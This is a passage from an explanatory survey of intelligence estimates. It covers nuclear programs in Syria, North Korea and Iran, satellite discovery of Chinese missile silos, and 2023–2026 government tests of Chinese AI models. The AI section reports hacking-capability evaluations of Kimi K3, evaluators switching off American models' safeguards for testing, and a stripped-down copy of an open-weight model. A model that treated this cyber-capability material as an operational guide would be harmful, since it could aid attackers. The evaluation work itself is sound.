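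The United States also held back because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan in the 1980s and against al-Qaeda after 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* (2005) recounts repeated failures to reconcile such aims with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. It is therefore hard to say how much of the delay was due to patience and how much to the need for Pakistan's help.

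The case for waiting is stronger for hardware than for information. Libya's centrifuges went to the United States in 2004, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a drawing. Gulf News' *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade* describes the IAEA's finding that the network kept much of its sensitive material in electronic form and may have had customers who are still unknown.

### The reactor at al-Kibar

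Syria bought nuclear help from North Korea. American agencies had suspected nuclear cooperation between the two for years, and satellites had photographed a large square building at al-Kibar, in the desert near the Euphrates, but analysts could not tell what it was for. In the spring of 2007 Israel gave Washington photographs taken inside the building, which housed a nuclear reactor. The Jewish Policy Center, an American advocacy group, writes that the Bush administration was "blindsided", which is fair as far as the reactor is concerned.

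The building contained a reactor similar to the one at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site. The Yongbyon reactor hall has a distinctive stepped outline, so the Syrians put up light outer walls and a false roof that made theirs look like a plain box. They drew cooling water from the river through buried pipes instead of building a cooling tower. The site had no obvious air defenses and no heavy security fence, either of which would have attracted attention.

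The photographs showed the reactor beneath the disguise. Workers were installing a steel liner in its thick concrete vessel, and the top of the vessel had rows of openings for fuel and control rods, in much the same pattern as at Yongbyon. Another showed a manager from Yongbyon's fuel plant standing next to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission.

In April 2008 American intelligence officials told reporters they had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons program. They had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the spent fuel and no work on a bomb. Yet the reactor had no power lines and was poorly suited to research, so its most plausible purpose was making plutonium. A reactor of this type produces roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. Running at about 25 megawatts for 300 days a year, it would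 produce about 6.75 kg annually, slightly more than the Nagasaki bomb contained.

The distinction affected the U.S. response. President George W. Bush later wrote that he told Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, he could not justify an attack on the building unless U.S. intelligence agencies were prepared to call it a weapons program. After the mistakes over Iraq, the agencies were not prepared to do so. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007, apparently before the reactor had started up.

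Syria said the building at al-Kibar had been an ordinary military one, cleared away the wreckage and put up a new structure there. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria claimed they came from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor. In 2024 it took samples at three other sites that might have been connected with al-Kibar, and the next year it reported that one of them also had particles of processed natural uranium. This strengthens the case that Syria had a wider program, but it is not evidence of work on a bomb.

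### North Korea's centrifuge hall

In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea denied it, and by 2007 American officials were less certain how far the work had gone. Koch reports in *Weapons grade*, a 2010 magazine article, that the political scientist Alexander Montgomery found the accusation dubious. Pakistan appeared to have passed on some centrifuges, but a few machines do not prove that a country has a developed program. Analysts had misjudged Libya by ignoring this point.

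On 12 November 2010 North Korea showed a centrifuge hall at Yongbyon to a group of American experts that included Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos. The hosts said the hall held 2,000 centrifuges. Hecker had expected to see a few dozen at most. The centrifuges looked modern, but he could not tell whether they were running. The hall was in an existing building that satellites had photographed many times. The hosts said construction had begun in April 2009, but Hecker doubted that anyone could have built and equipped such a plant so quickly without practicing somewhere else first.

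The hosts said the hall could do 8,000 units of enrichment work a year. A kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes roughly 200 units, so the same machines, connected differently, could make up to 40 kg a year, enough for one or two bombs. The visit proved the skeptics wrong about North Korea's ability, but it did not show that the 2002 warnings had been right about how soon a plant would be ready.

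### How often estimates ran high

*Misestimation*, a 2014 study by Montgomery and Adam Mount, compared American agencies' estimates of foreign nuclear programs with later evidence and classed each estimate as too high, too low or accurate. Overestimates were more common than underestimates.

The work had gone through several versions. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper, covered 16 of 25 states. According to Koch, Montgomery's 2010 count also covered 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, and found that the United States had overestimated nine of them. He argued that existing policy often distorted the analysis, so warnings became more ominous as relations worsened.

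North Korea was one of those nine overestimates, but the centrifuge hall undermined at least part of that classification within months. Such counts are provisional, and reclassifying one country would reduce the overestimates from nine of 16 to eight.

Other research is more mixed. An article in Good Authority, a political science publication, describes both exaggerated fears about nuclear programs and unexpected discoveries of real ones. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* examines American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina and finds that the agencies did not habitually exaggerate unless they expected an arms race. It also finds that more information about a government's intentions did not necessarily make the assessments more accurate.

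Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. One may grade each country once, while another grades every assessment, which gives more weight to countries with many reports. Individual grades can also be debatable. In 1969 British intelligence predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years, and India exploded its first device five years and four months later. The forecast was correct, but a minister who relied on it would have been badly surprised. The studies therefore provide better evidence that errors in both directions are common than they do for any particular ratio between them.

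### Iran after the strikes

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment plants in June 2025. The IAEA, which had been inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily, stopped when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

Its best figures are therefore from 13 June 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran then had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 60% material. The agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the 60% material was enough for about ten (440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25).

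Iran would probably want to enrich its 60% uranium further, to about 90%, but most of that work is already done, so a small hidden plant could be enough. Making 1 kg of 60% uranium takes about 145 kg of natural uranium, while making 1 kg at 90% takes only about 1.5 kg of the 60% material.

Iran and the IAEA agreed in September 2025 on how to resume inspections, but Iran ended the agreement that November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Between then and June, the agency inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. It had no access even to the other declared facilities that the 2025 strikes had left undamaged. It could not verify the size or location of Iran's uranium stock, the number of centrifuges, or whether enrichment had stopped. Some of these gaps began before the bombing, because Iran had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February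 2021.

The agency could still learn a little from commercial satellite images, which showed bomb damage and, early in 2026, regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. This traffic could mean repairs, guards or the removal of uranium. No inspector has checked whether the stock is still there. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that in June the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, spoke of a "widespread impression" that it had not moved.

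The IAEA is increasingly concerned about another enrichment plant, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, but Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the IAEA's report of 13 November as stating that the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

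In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, and inspectors visited Bushehr again. Two months later the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency's lack of access is not evidence that Iran is building a bomb, but it does mean that inspectors would have little chance of noticing if Iran were.

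The United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, hoping to find an insider. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that Iran called the reward appalling and suggested it could tempt inspectors to spy. Iran already accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. Grossi replied that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

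## Satellite images and open sources, 2010–2026

In the 1960s only governments had reconnaissance satellites such as Corona. By the 2010s private companies were selling satellite images of almost any place on Earth, and researchers outside government used them to look for weapons programs. In 2021 these researchers found three fields of missile silos in the deserts of northern China. The IAEA could also still buy satellite images after Iran shut out IAEA inspectors.

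### What a satellite can show

An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The table applies three resolutions to two objects from the Chinese case, a construction shelter 66 meters long and a silo hole 6 meters wide.

| Type of image | Width of one pixel | Pixels along the shelter | Pixels across the hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, a free European service | 10 m | About 7 | Less than 1 |
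| Dove satellites of the company Planet | 3 m | 22 | 2 |
| Sharpest commercial images | About 0.3 m | About 220 | 20 |

Sharper images cover less ground. Lewis and Eveleth estimate in *Chinese ICBM Silos* that a high-resolution image covers about 30 square miles, so covering the 700 square miles of the first silo field would have taken at least 24 images. Revisit time, the interval between pictures of the same place, also matters. Planet's satellites photographed the field almost every day. Analysts can therefore search with coarse, frequent images and order sharp ones of anything that looks interesting.

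Radar satellites send out their own pulses and record the echoes, so unlike ordinary cameras they work at night and through cloud. Radar can also penetrate some thin materials. In July 2021 a radar satellite imaged a fabric dome at one of the Chinese sites. The image showed some outlines under the dome, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction*, little was clear except the frame of an airlock.

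### The silo fields

The search began with a known missile training area at Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia. In August 2019 satellite images showed a hole six meters wide inside a wider, shallower one. The next month a large shelter covered the hole. Such shelters keep fresh concrete from freezing and hide the details from satellites. Similar shelters elsewhere might therefore have silos under them.

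Decker Eveleth, an incoming student at the Middlebury Institute in California, found about 120 construction sites near Yumen, in Gansu province, each roughly 3 km from its nearest neighbor. Shelters covered more than 100 of them. Some images taken before the shelters went up showed round holes. Trenches, presumably for cables, connected groups of ten sites to what looked like launch control centers.

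Other researchers soon found the same pattern in two more places. The 2026 counts come from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

| Field | Made public | Visible at the time | Silos, 2026 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | 30 June 2021 | About 120 sites | 120 |
| Hami | 26 July 2021 | 14 domes and 19 cleared sites | 110 |
| Yulin, also called Ordos | 12 August 2021 | At least 29 silos, 13 of them under domes | 90 |

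Hami was a good test of the method. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* reported that the federation's Matt Korda could see only 33 sites there, but that the outline of the grid suggested about 110. The later count matched that estimate.

Some Chinese media suggested that the sites were wind farms. The Federation had found another place in China with similar spacing where sharper images showed windmills, but windmills are much smaller than the shelters. By late 2021 more than 40 shelters had come down, and the images showed what looked like silo hatches.

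The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. warns China is building more nuclear missile silos* (2021) reports that US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, tweeted a news story about Hami and commented that the public had discovered "what we have been saying all along". Its commander, Admiral Charles Richard, encouraged people to keep looking. The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking* reports that the command also rejected the wind-farm explanation but released no images of its own. The command had access to secret intelligence, so its confirmation was good evidence, but the confirmation also helped the Pentagon argue for new American nuclear weapons. China neither confirmed nor denied that it was building silos.

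In 2019 the head of the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency predicted that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. Outside experts had reason to be skeptical, because in 1984 the same agency had projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, yet in 2020 the Pentagon still put the number in the low 200s. The silo fields persuaded some of the skeptics. The government seems to have known about the expansion already, so the researchers probably contributed most by making its warning believable.

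### What the images left open

Satellite images can't reliably show whether a closed silo contains a missile. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had likely loaded more than 100 of the new silos. Kristensen and his colleagues checked images from several companies and found no widespread loading. Korda (2026) suggests in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Pentagon may have relied on human sources or intercepted signals.

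As during the missile gap, a failed search proves little if coverage was poor. If satellites had a 5% chance of photographing each loading, 100 loadings should produce about five pictures. With a 1% chance, they should produce about one, which analysts could easily miss.

Satellite images are more informative when combined with other sources. In April and May 2024, covers appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen, too low for missiles to be loaded beneath them. Earlier that year, the press had reported American intelligence that corruption had left some Chinese silos with faulty lids, so the covers were probably there for repairs.

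The researchers also disagreed about the purpose of the silos. Jeffrey Lewis, Eveleth's colleague, thought China would probably move a small number of missiles among many silos, so that an attacker could not tell which ones to hit. Yumen's layout resembled an American plan from the 1970s to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters. Eveleth was neutral. The Pentagon's estimate that about a third of the silos hold missiles does not show whether Lewis was right, because China may intend to leave the rest empty or may still be filling them.

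Lewis and Eveleth thought the silos were likely for the DF-41, a missile that can carry several warheads. In July 2021 the Federation calculated that China's long-range missiles could carry 415 warheads if each new silo at Yumen and Hami held a single-warhead missile, but more than 875 if the silos held DF-41s with three warheads each. The Pentagon now says that the loaded silos contain DF-31-class missiles, which carry one warhead each according to Kristensen and his colleagues. A missile canister shown at a parade in September 2025 was also marked "DF-31BJ". The J probably stands for *jing*, the Chinese word for "well", which is also the army's word for a silo. The lower figure therefore looks more realistic, though pictures of the construction sites alone could not have shown this.

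The discovery of the silos still gave outsiders fairly long warning. Work at Yumen began in March 2020, about 15 months before the discovery became public. The Pentagon reported in October 2023, a little over two years after the discovery, that some silos held missiles. In 2026 the fields still seemed to be years from full operation.

### The glide vehicle of July 2021

On 27 July 2021, the day after the Hami discovery became public, China launched a glide vehicle that flew around the world. Most people learned of it only in October, from the *Financial Times*.

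The test seems to have combined a fractional orbital bombardment system with a glide vehicle. The orbital system puts a warhead into low orbit and brings it down before it completes a circuit of the Earth. The glide vehicle has no engine but can maneuver as it descends through the atmosphere. This weapon could arrive from an unexpected direction with little notice, unlike an ordinary long-range missile, which follows an arc that defenders can predict.

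The Pentagon says the Chinese system flew about 40,000 km in more than 100 minutes. It came down within two dozen miles of its target, according to *Chinese Hypersonic Glider Said to Fire Projectile* (Bugos, 2022). If it missed by nearly that much, most targets would have survived even a nuclear warhead, so the system was probably far from ready for use.

Commercial satellites are good at finding construction because it goes on for months, but this flight lasted only about two hours. Even a picture of the launch would not have shown what the rocket was for. China said it was testing a reusable spacecraft. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2021), a weapon is more likely, but tests of space planes and some orbital weapons could be indistinguishable.

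American commanders knew about the test long before the public did. In August General Glen VanHerck, who was responsible for defending North America, said that China had "just demonstrated" a hypersonic vehicle that would challenge existing warning systems. But intelligence officials had not expected the test, according to the *Financial Times* report cited in Axios' *Top general* (2021). General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called the test "very close" to a Sputnik moment.

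Critics replied that China had been able to hit the United States with nuclear missiles since the 1980s, and that American missile defenses were not designed to stop a Chinese attack. Breaking Defense's *Hypersonic space test fuels Sino American arms race* (2021) noted that the Soviet Union had deployed an orbital bombardment system from 1969 to 1983. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *De-hyping China’s Missile Test* concluded that the test demonstrated old technologies and was not particularly surprising.

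The critics are right that the test did not overturn the central assumption of American planners, that China could already destroy American cities. But China had combined the technologies in a new way, and VanHerck's concern about warning systems was reasonable. The test was a smaller surprise than Milley suggested, but his comparison to Sputnik was apt in one respect, because Sputnik had also shocked the public more than it changed what the government knew.

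### Three Russian programs

Sergiev Posad is one of the three military biological institutes that Russia never opened to Western visitors. Satellite images show that Russia began constructing about ten buildings there in 2022. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that some had features of laboratories for the most dangerous germs, including dozens of air-handling units on their roofs. Russia says the work is defensive. A defensive laboratory would need the same ventilation, so the images alone are weak evidence of a weapons program.

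In 2018 Russia announced the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile whose engine should give it almost unlimited range. In August 2019 an explosion at a test site on the White Sea killed five nuclear specialists and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. American officials said the Russians had been recovering a missile from the sea. In 2024 Eveleth and Lewis used commercial satellite images to identify a probable launch site next to a nuclear warhead store north of Moscow. In October 2025 Russia claimed that the missile had flown 14,000 km in about 15 hours. Open sources gave outsiders a much better idea of where the program was than of how well the missile worked.

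Almost all public information about the third program came from the US government. In February 2024 the White House confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, and officials later said that it involved a nuclear device. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many satellites, and a 1967 treaty bans placing nuclear weapons there. Russia denied the accusation. American officials have linked the program to Cosmos-2553, a Russian satellite in an unusual, high-radiation orbit. Private companies can track the satellite, but they cannot tell from its path whether the equipment on board is meant for a weapon.

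### What combat reveals

Claims about a new weapon are easier to judge once someone has used it. Tracy's *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* follows four Russian weapons through their first use in Ukraine. Analysts had overestimated some and underestimated others, but they soon came to treat all four as fairly ordinary.

| Weapon | Expectation | First use | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
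| Kinzhal, an air-launched hypersonic missile | Impossible to stop | March 2022 | Ukraine reportedly succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts to intercept it |
| Tsirkon, a hypersonic cruise missile | Harder to stop than the Kinzhal | February 2024 | Ukraine had reportedly intercepted slightly more than a third by the end of 2024 |
| Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile | Its use was largely unanticipated | November 2024 | Limited damage reported |
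| UMPK, a kit that turns old bombs into glide bombs | Crude, a sign of Russian desperation | Early 2023 | Very hard to intercept; Russia ordered more than 70,000 for 2025 |

Milley's views followed this pattern. He had said there was no defense against hypersonic weapons, but after Russia used the Kinzhal he said he had seen no "game-changing effects."

The glide bombs support Gray's claim that surprising uses of available technology are more likely than surprising inventions. But Tracy's evidence comes from one war and one class of weapon, and the interception rates are wartime claims. An ordinary missile can still be dangerous, since on these figures about three-quarters of attempts to stop a Kinzhal failed.

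Tracy's argument also has little bearing on the Chinese test. The Kinzhal is a modified version of a ground-launched missile with a range of about 500 km, so shooting one down is weak evidence about a glider arriving from orbit. Combat also corrects expectations only after the time for warning has passed. Tracy accepts that nuclear weapons do not fit the pattern, because they came to seem exceptional after their first use.

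### Where open sources fail

The most obvious gap in satellite coverage is work underground. Satellites have photographed two tunnel entrances at Yumen and eight at Hami, but nobody outside China can tell whether the tunnels will hold warheads. At Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, images show drill rigs and at least one new tunnel. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a small nuclear test in June 2020. The international monitoring network had recorded two small seismic events near the site on the day of the alleged test, but they were too weak for it to determine the cause. The construction is consistent with preparations for a test but does not prove that one took place.

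The purpose of a dual-use facility is hard to judge from satellite images. China is building two fast-breeder reactors at Xiapu, on its southeast coast. It says they are for civilian use, but by some estimates they could produce more than 330 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year. In October 2023 a satellite photographed what may have been steam from a cooling tower, a sign that the first reactor had started. Images cannot show how China will use the plutonium, and China has not reported its stock of separated plutonium to the IAEA since 2017.

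In 1998 India concealed its preparations for nuclear tests by timing the work around satellite passes. Daily images make this harder, because disturbed ground or a new road will probably still be there the next day. It is still possible, since satellites follow predictable orbits and a crew can finish a short job between two passes.

Governments can also restrict the supply of images. Until 2020, American rules barred US companies from selling images of Israel sharper than about 2 meters. In March 2025, the US government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been providing.

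Outside researchers also make mistakes, and their errors can spread quickly. Lewis and Eveleth first said that work at Yumen had started after February 2021, then found earlier construction that they had overlooked and published a correction. In a more serious case in 2011, a Georgetown University project led by Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official, studied China's missile tunnels and suggested that the country might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads. Most other estimates were in the low hundreds. Critics traced the high figures to a 1995 online essay. The tunnels were real, but their length did not show how many warheads China had.

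Kristensen and his colleagues warn that government and private reports often build on each other's estimates without making this clear, so agreement between them can be as misleading as the agreement about Iraq's mobile laboratories was.

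## Government assessments of foreign AI, 2023–2026

Satellite images of a data center show almost nothing about the AI model running inside. The best way to judge a model is to give it tasks, which anyone can do once its developer releases it. The American and British governments began publishing tests of Chinese models in 2025, after Chinese companies had twice surprised the U.S. government.

### Four surprises

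In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of its best AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. One aim was to keep Chinese factories from making chips at 14 nanometers or below (smaller numbers mean newer generations). In August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone. The Canadian firm TechInsights took one apart and found a 7-nanometer processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Raimondo told Congress that she was "upset" by the news but had no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale".

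That question was fair, since a factory that throws away much of its output can still supply enough chips for one phone model. But SMIC's ability to make 7-nanometer chips was already public. In July 2022, three months before the controls, TechInsights reported finding a simpler 7-nanometer SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, though it had been working on the revision before the phone appeared.

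The second surprise was R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025 for anyone to download. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that American policymakers had assumed China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale.

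Most AI researchers were not shocked by R1, because DeepSeek had shown a preview of it in November and published a paper in December on its underlying model. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the surprise on a lack of regular contact between officials and researchers, and on a failure of imagination. China watchers assumed that progress required better hardware, while DeepSeek tailored its software to the chips it had. Their source for the researchers' reaction is a discussion among Stanford faculty, not a survey, but the public record supports their account.

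After R1, the government began measuring Chinese models regularly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, was the best Chinese model at its release but still behind leading American ones.

The third surprise came the same month and concerned a chipmaking machine that nobody outside China could test. The newest chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, and it has never been allowed to sell them to China. In April 2025 its chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to build its own. In December Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year, with help from former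 ASML engineers. Chinese patents had already shown interest in the technology, but not how far the work had progressed.

The prototype could reportedly generate the light but had not made a working chip. The official target for working chips was 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was realistic. ASML took almost two decades to get from a prototype to commercial chips. The Reuters report relied on unnamed sources. It was a reason to expect working chips sooner, but a country can have the equipment without being able to make it work, as Libya did with its centrifuges.

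Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. President Trump had recently said that "we're beating China by a lot", and a week before the release the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that early assessments put K3 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but below the best American models. K3 therefore fell short of the frontier, as SemiAnalysis had predicted, but came closer than many had expected.

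K3 should have been less of a surprise than R1. Moonshot had released a major model every six months for a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put K3 about six months behind in *On Kimi K3* and noted that its preliminary score on a widely used index fell exactly on the Chinese trend line. Even so, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

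### How CAISI measures the lag

CAISI treats AI models like students taking an exam. Each model attempts tasks from several benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. The chance that a model succeeds at a task is:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results together.

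The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds is the same for every task. CAISI reports ability in points, on a scale where 400 points mean tenfold odds. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260:

10^((1260 − 800) / 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 therefore had about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. Each score has a margin of 28 points either way, so if the errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18. How much such an advantage shows depends on the difficulty of the task:

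| V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance at 14 times the odds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 95% | 99.6% |

CAISI converts a model's scores into a capability lag in months by comparing it with older American models. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out roughly eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

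CAISI's results show where the difference comes from:

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Translating software (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

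On the first three, which are well-known public benchmarks, V4 Pro came close to Opus 4.6 or, in mathematics, beat it. It fell well behind on the others, which DeepSeek had not reported. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are not public, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Current models also score so high on several of the public tests that there is little room for a gap between them. DeepSeek chose which results to publish, while CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions, so it is unlikely to have set the model up badly.

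The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a steady gap where CAISI shows a widening one. A finding that China lags makes the Commerce Department, which enforces the export controls, look effective, but a department that wanted stricter controls might prefer China to look close behind. Choosing the benchmarks in advance limits bias in either direction, though outsiders cannot check results on private tests.

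The method also reduces each model to a single ability score, so the measured lag depends on which skills are counted. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. There was almost no lag in mathematics but a large one in hacking.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

The gap in cyber capabilities was still large in July. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after K3's release. In one test, models had to break into a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5.

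In the other test, models received 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and had to write attacks that exploited them. The best American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 did so in none.

K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times. If K3's true success rate is 10% and its attempts are independent, an attacker who tried 22 times would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. A real network would be harder to attack, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and Moonshot planned to make it open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards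 to measure their full ability, so ordinary users of those models would have got less help.

### Why the gap looks different in each study

Estimates of the American lead over China in AI in 2026 ranged from almost nothing to nine months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put it at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months. A UK AISI study reported by NDTV found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence, a research group, calculated a gap of 3%, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months.

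| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Asia Society | Leading models of each country | 2–3 months |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and older American models | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, in NDTV | Open-weight models and the closed frontier | 4–7 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | Kimi K3 and the best American models, network attack | Step 17 against step 28.5 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October | Best Chinese and American scores on LiveBench | 3% |
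| Ahmed, November | Possible future lag | Up to 9 months |

Most of these figures can be true together because they measure different things. The 3% is a difference in scores on one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Converting that gap into months requires knowing how fast scores rise. The gap is also weak evidence of hacking ability, where the Chinese model was far behind in the July test. Although the two LiveBench scores were close, only three of the benchmark's top 15 models were Chinese.

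A gap in points can also widen while the lag in months shrinks. Suppose American models improve by 30 points a month and Chinese models are ten months behind, a gap of 300 points. If American progress then doubles to 60 points a month and the lag falls to six months, the gap grows to 360 points. CAISI could therefore be right that the gap is widening, and UK AISI right that the lag is getting shorter.

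The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. A country's lag is smallest just after it releases a strong model, then grows by a month for every month that it releases nothing better while the other side keeps improving. CAISI measured V4 Pro at its release, so the lag it reported is close to the minimum for that model.

Ahmed's nine months is a forecast of what could happen under new American restrictions. A rule that took effect on 19 November limits Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centers abroad. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all foreign computing power. They also said that another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had missed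 its planned release date, partly because American companies were getting better at preventing distillation, which is training a model on a more capable model's answers.

Companies and researchers disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with its models, and American security agencies issued an advisory on the practice the same month (listed in NSA's *News & Highlights*, 2026). Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance, and a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind thought it could not be the whole explanation. The more Chinese models depend on distillation, the more their progress follows American progress, and the less likely they are to overtake American models this way.

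The Asia Society's estimate of a two-to-three-month lag is the hardest to reconcile with the others. CAISI found a similar lag when it looked only at the tests DeepSeek had chosen. A lag of four to eight months is better supported for general ability in mid-2026, and 80,000 Hours estimates six and a half months across dozens of tests.

### A warning about models at home

On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned business leaders that advanced AI would transform both attack and defense. They wrote in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that "the timeline is not years, it is months". According to CyberScoop, the agencies expected powerful hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year, and cited no secret sources.

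Axios' *Behind the Curtain* connected the warning to foreign competition. Officials told Axios that Chinese and Japanese models had narrowed the gap with the best American models faster than intelligence agencies had expected. But American models had also beaten forecasts. In December 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026 the newest American models could complete longer tasks than that trend implied.

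The institute had tested many of these models, often before their release. Its forecast still underestimated their progress, which suggests that access to a program does not guarantee an accurate estimate of how fast it will advance.

American models give governments some warning of what foreign models will soon be able to do. If Chinese models lag by six months, a defender who sees a new hacking ability in an American model has about six months before a Chinese model offers it, probably as a free download. Developers cannot recall a model once it has been released that way. In August 2026 the company behind GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, delayed the model's release for two weeks over concerns about its hacking ability. People then downloaded it more than 1.4 million times, and within days someone had posted a version without its safeguards, according to the news site Minval.

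### Hidden models and the fear of losing

These tests cover only models that developers have released or let others use. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, told Axios it was quite possible that the Chinese "have things privately that are really, really good". He may be right, but American companies also hold back their strongest models, so secrecy alone does not give China an advantage.

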